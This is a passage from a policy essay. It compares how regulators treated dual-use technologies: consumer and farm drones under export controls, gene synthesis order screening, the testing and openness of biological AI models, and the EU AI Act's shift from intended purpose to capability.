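| Endurance and wind | Flies for 30 to 60 minutes and can handle gusts of 46.3 km/h (25 knots) | Flies for 25 minutes |

The drone falls far below the missile limits. Even the heaviest aircraft that counts as a small drone under US law weighs about a twentieth of the 500 kg payload limit. To cover 300 km in a 25-minute flight, the camera drone would have to fly at 720 km/h.

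But it only just escapes the endurance limits. It would need a licence for most destinations if its battery lasted 40 minutes and its maker had designed it to cope with strong gusts. The wind test had caught many widely available commercial drones by 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, by another firm, Steptoe, says that the American entry covered most commercially available drones before officials changed it that August. So although the missile limits missed consumer drones altogether, the endurance limits missed the simpler models but caught more of the others as batteries and stabilisation improved.

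On paper, the EU's dual-use list was broader until 2015. It described drones that could navigate by themselves or fly beyond the operator's direct vision, which many camera drones can do. The EU then adopted the internationally agreed endurance limits, according to LexBlog. This narrowed the wording just before armed groups' use of small drones became widely known.

Farm drones faced more difficulty under the missile regime. A crop sprayer with a large tank could reach the regime's spraying limit even if it was sold to farmers, because the limit was based on what the equipment could do.

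### Islamic State, Ukraine and the response

From about 2016, Islamic State fighters in Iraq and Syria made it clear that consumer drones had military uses. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, report that armed groups have misused commercial drones and free software for almost a decade, including to get around no-fly zones. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, both armies used small drones on a much larger scale. Righetti and Boulanin think falling prices were the main reason Ukrainian soldiers could adapt commercial models, though 3D printing and free software also helped.

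They also caution that military use is not necessarily misuse. A country defending itself may have good reason to convert a camera drone, so counting every conversion as a harm would overstate the total. They worry that militias and terrorists can do the same. They judge that any motivated individual or group could now build such an improvised weapon from commercial parts, and say that robotics has no specific regulation to prevent it.

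Export officials had reasons for looking at endurance and payload. Military drones tend to have more of both and to cost more, according to *Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Grand-Clément and Bajon, 2023), an introduction from the UN's disarmament research institute. But small drones became useful in war because they were cheap, easy to fly and available in such large numbers that an army could afford to lose hundreds. Limits on how far a single aircraft can fly don't account for that advantage, so the failure was partly one of measuring the wrong capability. Small drones are also hard to regulate because the civilian and military versions may be the same product, a problem central to Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's theory of arms control.

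The US response to drones as weapons focused on stopping them in flight. In October 2018, about two years after the Islamic State's drone attacks drew attention, the act that repealed section 336 also allowed the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice to disable drones that threatened certain protected sites. Officials had cited the Islamic State when they asked for this power. Counter-drone equipment may also interfere with other aircraft, and US law requires the FAA to work with other departments to keep it from disrupting airports and air traffic services. In December 2025, Congress extended counter-drone powers to trained state and local police.

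In July 2023, about 17 months after the invasion of Ukraine, China, where most consumer drones are made, announced export controls on some drone engines, sensors and communications equipment, and temporary controls on certain consumer drones. It also prohibited exports of other civilian drones for military use. In 2024 it lifted the temporary controls on consumer models but kept a ban on exporting drones not on its control list when the seller knows, or should know, that the buyer wants them for military or terrorist purposes. The timing suggests that the war influenced the controls, though China was also in a trade dispute with the United States over advanced technology. DJI, the largest manufacturer, had already suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022.

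A ban that depends on the buyer's purpose is hard to enforce when shops sell the product by the million. Buyers can lie, and drones can change hands several times before they reach a battlefield. Restricting ordinary sales instead would affect a great many photographers and farmers for each fighter it delayed.

American leniency towards hobbyists probably did little to help the Islamic State. The group would not have registered its drones with the FAA, and US aviation law did not apply to shops in the Middle East. If the main manufacturing countries had controlled sales earlier, the group's supplies might have been less reliable, but the parts and software were already widely available. The stronger criticism of section 336 concerns air safety in the United States. Congress barred the FAA from making new rules for hobby aircraft in 2012, just before sales took off, and undoing that mistake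 took six years and two court cases. Legislators had good evidence that club members flew safely, but they could have rewarded that record without prohibiting future rules. Under its existing approach, the FAA could have left the clubs alone and still responded when a different group of people started flying different aircraft.

### Foreign drones and easier exports in 2025 and 2026

Recent US policy has made it harder to sell foreign drones in America and easier to export American ones. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made drone models, which need its approval because they use radio. Officials cited the risk of surveillance, stolen data and attacks, as well as dependence on foreign suppliers. Models already approved could stay on the market, although an older drone may collect the same images as its replacement. In August 2026 the president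 added tariffs on imported drones, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls Alongside President's New Tariffs* (2026).

These measures depend mainly on where a drone comes from, so an American drone with the same range and camera does not face them. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the August measures as an attempt to strengthen the domestic industry and address concerns about supply chains and national security. Cozen O'Connor's *Hot Drone Summer* likewise describes a government-wide effort to keep foreign manufacturers from saturating the US market. Data security and trade rivalry explain these limits better than the conversion of hobby drones into weapons does, since American drones could be converted too.

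US export controls, by contrast, became looser. In June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Unleashing American Drone Dominance", directing the Commerce Department to speed up exports of civilian drones. In January 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security let companies send commercial drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar members without a licence. It also made it easier to send certain cargo and crop-spraying drones to close allies, provided that they could not carry 500 kg for 300 km. The bureau estimated that the changes would save only 30 licence applications a year. The low figure could mean that the controls had been a small burden, or that they had discouraged companies from trying to export.

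In August, BIS's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) went further, dropping the wind test and raising the endurance threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours. Drones below that threshold are still subject to controls on military buyers and uses, as Mondaq reports, and to the missile controls on range. Even in the strictest missile category, officials have considered exports of large drones slower than 800 km/h case by case since January 2021, instead of following a policy of denial, according to BIS's *UAV Policy FAQs*.

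BIS gave "broad foreign availability" as its reason for relaxing controls on drones with less than an hour's endurance. In January it said that consumers could now buy capabilities "that once provided a military advantage", and at much lower prices. It did not argue that small drones had proved harmless, and four years of war in Ukraine had shown that they were not. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls for Drones Eased Again*, BIS described the change in August as shifting attention from widely available products to capabilities that adversaries could use against the United States. Civilian success lowered scrutiny by making control look futile, much as it had with encryption.

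The comparison with encryption is only partly convincing. Like encryption, drones have many lawful customers and foreign substitutes that are easy to find. But encryption also protects the people who use it, while owning a camera drone does little to protect anyone from an armed one. The case for easier drone exports therefore depends much more on foreign availability. The case is strong for short-range camera drones, since a buyer refused by an American company can order a Chinese model. It is weaker for drones that fly for nearly three hours. At 100 km/h, one could cover almost 300 km, just short of the missile limit, and in January BIS had claimed broad foreign availability only for drones that fly for less than an hour.

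## Gene synthesis: screening orders for DNA

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. A customer sends a sequence, the string of chemical letters that carries genetic information, and the company builds and ships the molecule. Some suppliers sell only short strands, and others sell whole genes. Laboratories can also buy machines called benchtop synthesizers and make DNA themselves. Companies sell RNA, a related molecule, in much the same way, and official rules cover both as "nucleic acids".

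*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that most DNA orders come from drug companies, universities and contract laboratories. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) lists medical products, recycling, energy production and new materials among the uses of synthetic DNA. Almost all of these orders are harmless, because few sequences come from anything dangerous and few buyers want to hurt anyone.

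The exceptions matter because a virus's genome can be enough to make the virus. In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from a live virus. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, described the work as a warning about terrorism. In *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) note that the result changed the policy debate, although it was not surprising because other researchers had shown the principle in 1981. They also note some biosecurity specialists' objection that buying DNA is only the first step in a complicated process and that there are other ways to obtain a pathogen. Screening therefore obstructs one of several routes, but a single success with a contagious pathogen could hurt far more people than an armed camera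 drone.

### Checking the sequence and the customer

Suppliers screen each order with software that compares the sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. They also check that customers are who they claim to be and have a legitimate reason to order.

Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was one of the first companies to screen orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it tested a program that compared orders with the genomes of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that US regulators consider a severe threat. Staff followed up on the orders that the program flagged.

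The sequence check concerns capability, since a toxin gene is the same molecule whether a vaccine laboratory or a poisoner orders it. The customer check concerns who is ordering and why. A good purpose can justify filling an order for a dangerous sequence, but it does not exempt the order from the sequence check. The American exemption for hobby drones was more lenient, because a recreational purpose could free an aircraft from new rules altogether.

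Lists measure capability only roughly because they identify DNA by its resemblance to known threats rather than by what it would do in a living cell. At a November 2009 meeting to review a code of conduct, several companies debated whether to work out the function of the genes customers ordered. Mehta and Hopkins warn that lists may quickly become obsolete now that AI tools can help design new sequences.

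Because malicious orders are so rare, nearly all alarms are false. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them malicious. If its software flags that one and 1 percent of the rest, staff have to examine about 1,000 orders to find it. At an hour each, that is roughly six months' work for one person. Software that flagged only 0.1 percent of harmless orders would cut the work to about 100 hours, but it might miss the malicious one.

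Gene synthesis companies disagreed in 2009 over how to screen orders. An association founded by German suppliers wanted human experts to assess the closest match to each order. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed comparing orders automatically with a regularly updated list, which was faster and cheaper but less comprehensive. Critics replied that many firms already did better, and by September the two companies had withdrawn the plan.

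Screening can fail. In 2006, the Guardian newspaper bought a fragment of smallpox DNA, designed to be as harmless as possible, from a commercial supplier.

### From guidance to a condition of funding

In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended mandatory common standards for screening DNA orders. It also recommended tying federal research money to the use of compliant suppliers. A group of officials from several agencies, which first met in June 2007, preferred voluntary guidelines.

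In November 2009, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft of its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*, whose stated aim was to reduce the risk that "individuals with ill intent" might exploit commercial synthesis. About a week earlier, five companies had announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, with a common protocol for checking sequences and customers. HHS published the final guidance in October 2010. Max Ryadnov, a chemist at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, says in The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* that DNA companies understand the risks, while governments are "very slow".

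In 2023 HHS extended its voluntary guidance, previously addressed to suppliers, to everyone involved in selling or using synthetic DNA and RNA. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office responsible for the guidance, suppliers should verify the legitimacy of each recipient of a sequence of concern, and all parties should keep records of such transfers. Makers of benchtop synthesis machines should identify these sequences before a machine produces them.

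The White House framework of April 2024 was the first federal screening policy with a financial consequence. From 26 April 2025, agencies that fund life-science research were to require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers certified their own compliance, and a customer could meet the requirement by finding that statement on the supplier's website, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025).

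On 5 May 2025, nine days after that requirement was due to begin, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The order called for stronger enforcement but immediately put the existing requirement in doubt. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening is still tied to research funding but relies much less on suppliers' own assurances. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify the services that screen sequences. Health officials will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers must use a verified screening service, check customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. NIST already has some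 experience of testing and published a comparison of several screening tools in 2025, according to *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid orders*.

A grant recipient that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Older machines are exempt, which is a form of grandfathering, though the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins for them.

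*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Science, shows that biosecurity specialists welcomed the policy with some reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the policy would make misuse harder and hoped it would lead suppliers to screen all their customers.

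### What is binding in December 2026

No federal law yet requires every company that sells DNA in the United States to screen its orders. Some older laws apply to everyone. For example, researchers need government authorisation to hold the genomes of certain select agents, and since 2004 anyone who synthesises the smallpox virus without permission has faced at least 25 years in prison. These laws restrict particular materials but contain no guidance for suppliers on recognising them in an order.

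| Measure | Whom it covers | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules and the 2004 smallpox law | Anyone in the United States dealing with the listed material | Binding |
| HHS guidance of 2023 | Suppliers, users and makers of benchtop machines | Voluntary; the 2026 policy will replace the relevant parts |
| US national policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science money and the suppliers they use | Condition of funding, fully in force from October 2027 |
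| S. 3741 | All suppliers selling to people in the United States | Bill in the Senate |
| H.R. 3029 | NIST, which would develop voluntary standards | Passed by the House, not yet law |
| UK guidance of October 2024 | Suppliers and users | Voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act | Businesses that make or sell nucleic acids in the EU | Proposal; would be binding |

The national policy requires only federally funded laboratories to use an approved supplier, even when a laboratory without federal money orders the same sequence for the same experiment. The most likely reason is that a president can attach conditions to research grants without a new statute, whereas imposing a general duty on private companies normally requires an act of Congress.

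The most ambitious proposal is a Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for screening orders and customers. Officials would test suppliers at random intervals, and a company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages. A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, has been in committee since August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*.

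In June 2026 a coalition that included AI sceptics, life scientists and the heads of major AI companies asked Congress to make screening mandatory, according to HEAL Security. The bill that has advanced furthest, which passed the House in July, would not require it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 3029* (2026) would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's work on screening standards, and the House Science Committee praises it in *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* for strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". Any of these bills not enacted by the end of the current Congress in January 2027 will lapse.

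The EU's December 2025 proposal would have member states audit suppliers according to risk, with penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. Britain's guidance resembles the 2023 American guidance and has no comparable link to research funding. New Zealand has also considered a mandate, but the bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

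### Why screening stayed voluntary

According to Epstein and colleagues, officials chose voluntary guidance to balance innovation and security, to update the rules easily as the science changed, and to avoid building a new regulatory system. The advisory board had also warned that scientists did not agree on how to define a dangerous sequence. Officials did not cite a clean record, and the relevant record was short. Scientists had been making DNA for decades, but gene-length sequences were still a small part of the market in 2006.

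Companies were reluctant to screen partly because expert review was expensive and the falling price of DNA left them little margin to pay for it. But thin margins better explain why companies might skip screening than why governments would let them. A company that screens has good reason to want a law requiring its rivals to do the same, because otherwise they can avoid the expense. According to NTI, the preamble to the 2026 policy acknowledges this competitive disadvantage, and major US suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole American market.

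Gene synthesis companies therefore behaved differently from software exporters and drone hobbyists, who campaigned against controls. The first industry consortium, formed in 2006, wanted sound regulation in place before anything bad happened, though it also wanted to head off laws it considered badly drafted, like the smallpox law, whose definition arguably covered the virus used in the vaccine. Self-interest may also be involved now. Many leading firms already meet the standards in S. 3741, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) noted when it welcomed the bill, so compliance would cost them less than it would cost a newcomer. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench large companies, and suggest that outside screening services could spare smaller ones the expense of building their own.

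International competition is a weaker explanation here than it was for encryption. American export rules burdened American software companies but not their foreign rivals. Screening rules can apply to any supplier, American or foreign, that sells to American buyers, who account for about 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. China has no national screening policy, yet large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the international consortium and attest that they screen. Legislators still worry about competition, and even S. 3741 begins with a warning that the United States could lose its lead in biotechnology.

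The lack of a known attack probably had an indirect effect by making it easier to delay mandatory screening. Screening stayed voluntary after the poliovirus experiment and the advisory board's report, and this may have been because officials found it hard to act without an emergency. They may also have believed that the companies were dealing with the problem, and the consortium's protocol gave them some grounds for that belief. There is no good way to separate the two explanations.

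However, scrutiny later rose despite this record. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 since 2022. The total includes letters, reports and bills that never became law, so it measures attention better than legal force. They attribute the increase to earlier reconstructions of pathogens, the coronavirus pandemic, the risk that AI could help people make biological weapons, and a favourable political climate. None of these was an attack with mail-order DNA, so officials became more worried even though the technology's own record had hardly changed.

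Voluntary guidance was reasonable in 2010, when screening methods were immature and the leading companies were ahead of the government. It was much harder to defend by 2024, when large suppliers commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently. A mandate would mostly have required the rest of the industry to do what its leaders had shown to be practical. Regulators had no wave of attacks to cite as evidence, but a single dangerous order could do enough damage that it was unwise to wait for one.

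### Trusted customers and suspicious orders

Suppliers check customers partly so that they can approve legitimate orders that screening has flagged. A laboratory working on a vaccine may need DNA from a dangerous virus, and refusing every flagged order would obstruct research that protects people. Customers also want suppliers to keep their orders confidential, because a sequence may be valuable intellectual property. Suppliers that depend on their customers' trust find it difficult to report one to the police.

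Supporters of stricter screening accept much of this argument. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants 90 percent of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests, but it also wants DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy.

S. 3741 would let suppliers offer a faster review to universities and other institutions "with demonstrated records of legitimacy". This would make a benign history a reason for less scrutiny, though the history is the buyer's rather than the technology's.

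An institution's good reputation is weak evidence that a particular order is safe. A large university may employ thousands of scientists, and its record combines all their purchases. Nearly all of those purchases will have been for sequences that raised no concern, so they do not show how carefully the university handles a dangerous one. The record also cannot rule out a dishonest employee or an impostor.

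The record is better evidence about the institution. It can show that a university exists, runs real laboratories and has staff who answer questions, and a supplier has little reason to check this again for each harmless order. A flagged order raises different questions, such as who will use the DNA, for which project and under whose supervision. The bill does not specify how a faster review would treat flagged orders. The rules should let suppliers shorten their checks on an institution with a good record, but still require them to ask all the questions about a flagged order.

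The national policy gives universities a reason to watch their own purchases, because one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Esvelt expects the policy to create a lot of work for university biosafety officers. These officers are also best placed to tell a supplier whether a flagged order belongs to an approved project.

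## AI models for drug discovery and biology

Scientists increasingly use AI models trained on molecules, protein structures or genetic sequences to help decide what a strand of DNA should contain before they order it. Some of these models predict how a protein or virus will behave. Others propose a new molecule, protein or gene for a given job, such as blocking a receptor involved in a disease. University researchers develop most of these models and publish them much as they would any other scientific result.

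### The toxicity study of 2022

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used a model of this kind to look for new drugs. A Swiss government laboratory that specialises in defence against chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak at a conference about how such technology could be misused. To prepare, the company's scientists tested whether their model could also propose highly toxic molecules. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues reported in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) that it produced about 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including known chemical warfare agents and new structures that the model predicted to be even more toxic.

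Nobody made or tested any of these molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer research, points out that the study therefore showed how easily a drug-discovery model can be redirected, but did not show that the new structures were poisonous. Chemists already knew how dangerous the familiar agents were, and anyone making one would still have needed skill, equipment and government-restricted ingredients.

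The researchers called themselves naive. They wrote that they had spent decades using computers to improve human health and that, until the invitation, it had never occurred to them that someone might misuse their work. Even their projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not alarmed them. They had been vaguely aware of security concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals, but thought these did not apply to people who worked mainly on computers.

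This is rare first-hand evidence that a benign history can make people less alert to risk. But the authors blamed their complacency on both the good purpose of their work and its being virtual, and the second reason would have applied to software built for any purpose. They were also chemists, and biologists may have been more alert. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* notes that most attention to dual-use research over the past two decades has gone to biology and powerful AI.

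### How many models have safeguards

In 2025 the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated AI tools for biology in a Global Risk Index. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and picked 57 of the most advanced for closer assessment (Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). The rating combined how useful a tool's capabilities would be for misuse with how mature and available it was.

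RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the 57 tools "red" (high concern) and 15 "amber" (to be assessed case by case). Several of the red tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Over 60 percent of the red tools, or at least eight, were open source. The index was designed to pick out tools for deeper assessment, so a red rating does not prove that anyone could build a weapon with the tool.

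The research group Epoch AI surveyed a wider range of models in 2026, commissioned by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including the leading general-purpose language models. Only 3.2 percent had any documented safeguard, such as a filter on harmful outputs, a limit on who could use the model, or the removal of dangerous sequences from its training data. Developers reported assessing the risks or testing for dangerous abilities before release for only 3 percent of the models.

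General-purpose models account for much of even these low figures. Of those models, 95 percent had safeguards, compared with 1.4 percent of the specialised ones, or about 17 of nearly 1,200. Developers published the code needed to run about 58 percent of all the models, and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of 23 percent. The code is of little use without the weights. However, many of these models are small, and 46 percent came with their training data, so another laboratory could often train its own copy. Only 3.8 percent were available solely through an online interface, where developers can monitor their use.

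Epoch AI's researchers used a language model to extract most of this information from papers. They checked every model recorded as having safeguards but reviewed only 72 prominent models in full, so they may have missed some safeguards. They could also see little of what drug companies build in-house. But they would have to have missed a great many safeguards to close the gap between 95 percent and 1.4 percent.

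Many of the 1,196 models would be of little use to an attacker even without safeguards, so their developers had no obvious reason to add them. RAND's finding is more troubling because it concerns the few tools that specialists had already identified as risky, most of which anyone could copy.

### What general-purpose models go through

OpenAI gave SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, access to its general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before releasing it on 17 November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers received several versions, including one without biological safeguards, so refusals could not hide the model's capabilities. The model scored about 61 percent on a test of difficult virology questions, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6 percent.

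The testers also asked the model to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. The version without safeguards reached 78 to 107 percent of the published performance, depending on the tool.

OpenAI also ran its own tests. Its system card for the model devotes 16 pages to biology, according to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In one test, the model had to predict the results of 21 unpublished laboratory experiments.

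Very few specialised models receive comparable scrutiny. One exception is Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. Its developers assessed the risks before release and left certain viral sequences out of the training data. Epoch AI cautions that when a model's weights are public, users may be able to restore a missing capability with further training, which weakens this safeguard.

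### Purpose, size and laboratory skill

The testimony of Urbina and his colleagues suggests that a scientific purpose lowers suspicion, but OpenAI's handling of GPT-Rosalind suggests the opposite. OpenAI built the model specifically for life-science research, and that purpose led it to limit access more tightly than it does for the general-purpose models it sells to everyone. It offers GPT-Rosalind only through trusted access, and its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* says that customers must be doing legitimate research with clear public benefit, under strong safety oversight. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes tests of virology troubleshooting and protein function.

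Officials have also been warier of biological models than of general ones. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to report a general model to the government if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a biological model if it took more than 10²³.

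The kind of organisation that builds a model seems to predict scrutiny better than the model's purpose does. Large AI companies employ safety staff, publish policies on dangerous capabilities and expect criticism if they skip a test. A university group with three doctoral students does none of this, and it usually builds its reputation by publishing quickly and sharing its work. Purpose may still matter indirectly, because people build scientific tools at universities, where open sharing is normal. The surveys cannot separate the effect of a model's purpose from the effect of the organisation that built it.

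The law's limited coverage of biological models has more to do with their size than with their deployment history. Among the biological models whose training compute Epoch AI could estimate, the largest used about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of what leading general-purpose models need. All of them fall below the EU's compute threshold, and the lower threshold in the American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, would have covered only the largest. Biological models are unlikely to reach the EU threshold soon. Villalobos and Atanasov found in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that these models scaled up rapidly between 2017 and 2021 but much more slowly afterwards.

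Compute thresholds cannot explain why so few developers test voluntarily. They are also a poor guide to danger in this field. Epoch AI thinks progress depends more on the amount and quality of data than on computing power, so a small model trained on the right data could be more dangerous than a much larger one.

The need for laboratory skill is a better reason for leniency, because a design can't hurt anyone until someone manages to make it. In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues concluded from the available evidence that neither language models nor biological tools posed an immediate risk, though they considered much of that evidence speculative or immature. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), RAND's Brent and McKelvey argued that general-purpose models could already guide a motivated person in developing a biological weapon. Both assessments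 concern models that are now well out of date.

But a person who gets advice from a chatbot needs the same laboratory, so the need for one cannot by itself justify testing chatbots more thoroughly than specialised tools. It helps explain the gap in testing only because specialised tools are harder for novices to use. A protein-design model produces coordinates and sequences that mean little to most people, while a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and has many more users. However, people who can use a specialised tool are also more likely to have the laboratory skill.

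AI agents are making specialised tools easier to use. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that they can choose a suitable tool, operate it and interpret the results for someone without the training. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude models designed binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target and are the starting point for many drugs. Each attempt took 24 to 48 hours. Staff gave the models general knowledge about such projects in the instructions, but the models made every design decision and installed and ran open-source design tools. Outside laboratories made the proteins. Claude had designed working binders for 14 of the 15 targets that gave clear results. About a quarter of the designs worked, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*.

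Biological AI models can also replace some laboratory work. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) describes models that increasingly predict results that once required repeated experiments, some on animals. Someone still has to make the physical product but may need fewer attempts to find a design worth making.

### The case for open release

Scientists have good reasons to publish their models. Others can then check the results, correct mistakes and adapt the model to a new disease without starting again. About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's survey were further trained versions of existing models, and 58 of them came from the ESM-2 family of protein models. Free access also matters to laboratories with little money. *HybridMolGen*, a 2026 paper on a drug-design model, acknowledges that the method could generate toxic compounds, but promises to release trained versions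 with toxicity filters that run on modest hardware, so that the capability isn't confined to rich institutions.

Researchers have defended this principle publicly. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published a *Nature* paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, but did not release the code. More than 1,000 scientists endorsed a protest letter arguing that they could not properly test or build on the work. The company released the code for non-commercial use that November. Like the hobby drone pilots who wrote to Congress, these scientists were users defending their access to something they valued, but they also had a strong argument that science depends on checking other people's claims.

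Protein designers have also proposed putting controls at a different point, DNA synthesis. In March 2024, more than 90 of them signed a statement that the benefits of current AI tools in their field far outweighed the potential for harm, and promised to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. This would let ideas circulate freely while adding a check before designs are physically made. The approach is sensible, but it requires reliable screening, which many buyers can still avoid.

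Developers also can't recall copies of an openly released model if a later test shows that it is dangerous. In *Safeguarding against global catastrophe*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends a middle course called managed access, in which developers sort tools by risk and verify the users of the riskier ones. Epoch AI does something similar with its own survey, omitting details about safeguards from the public version but letting people with a legitimate interest ask for them.

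Openness is a good default for most biological models. It is much harder to defend for a tool that predicts how a pandemic virus could escape immunity, because the possible harm is so large. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) proposes that, before releasing a model, developers test first for such high-consequence capabilities. This rule would require little of most university laboratories.

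### GPT-6 and the line between the two kinds of model

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* showed that general-purpose models can do some protein design themselves. GPT-6 models designed protein shapes and sequences through reasoning and ordinary code, whereas Anthropic's Claude had operated specialised tools.

In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, 35 of the 322 designs (10.9 percent) bound, with at least one success for every target. A second experiment tested whether the models could write new sequences for existing proteins. They redesigned the binding parts of six nanobodies, which are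 small antibody-like proteins, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound.

The report in 凤凰网 compares the 10.9 percent with the 19 percent reported by the developers of RFdiffusion, a leading specialised model. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. In a computer-based test of designing proteins around a required feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, while an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7 percent of its designs, against RFdiffusion's 27.8 percent. None of these proteins was a weapon, and open tools could already design binders. The results are therefore better evidence of where the capability can now be found than of how much danger it adds.

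General-purpose models that can design proteins undermine any rule that sorts models by their training data. GPT-6 would not have counted as a biological model under the 2023 US executive order on AI, because it was not trained mainly on biological data. It still gets tested because it is large and comes from a company that tests its models. A specialised model that designs proteins equally well may not be tested. The two models' capabilities are now too similar to justify such a large difference in scrutiny.

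SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra could rebuild published specialised tools from their papers, so restricting only specialised tools would achieve less than it once did. Testing only general-purpose models would not show what an expert can do with a specialised tool. Testers also need to examine the two together, because an agent that fails a design task alone may succeed with a free tool it downloads.

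A common standard would apply the same threshold to every model that can do a given task, such as designing a protein with a specified function. Fully testing every university model would be wasteful, but RAND and its partner have shown how to avoid that by narrowing 1,131 tools to 57 and then to 13. Regulators could start by requiring tests of new models with capabilities like those of the 13, whether they come from a university or OpenAI.

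## The EU AI Act: from intended purpose to capability

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified AI products by the purpose their makers intended, rather than by what the products could do. The law published in July 2024 kept that system but added a chapter on general-purpose models, with duties that apply however customers use the model. The three years of negotiation in between are well documented, so we can see why legislators made the change.

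### The same model in three products

The 2021 proposal distinguished between unacceptable, high and limited risks, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). A product's use determined its category. For example, software that screens job applicants could face strict obligations, while a spam filter would not (Uuk, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, 2026).

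The concept of intended purpose comes from EU product safety law, as CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* explains. The concept suits products built for one job, such as a lift. The maker knows what the lift is for, so an inspector can work out how it might hurt someone and test for that.

Suppose instead that a company builds three products on the same language model. One helps office workers write letters, one transcribes job interviews, and one ranks job applicants.

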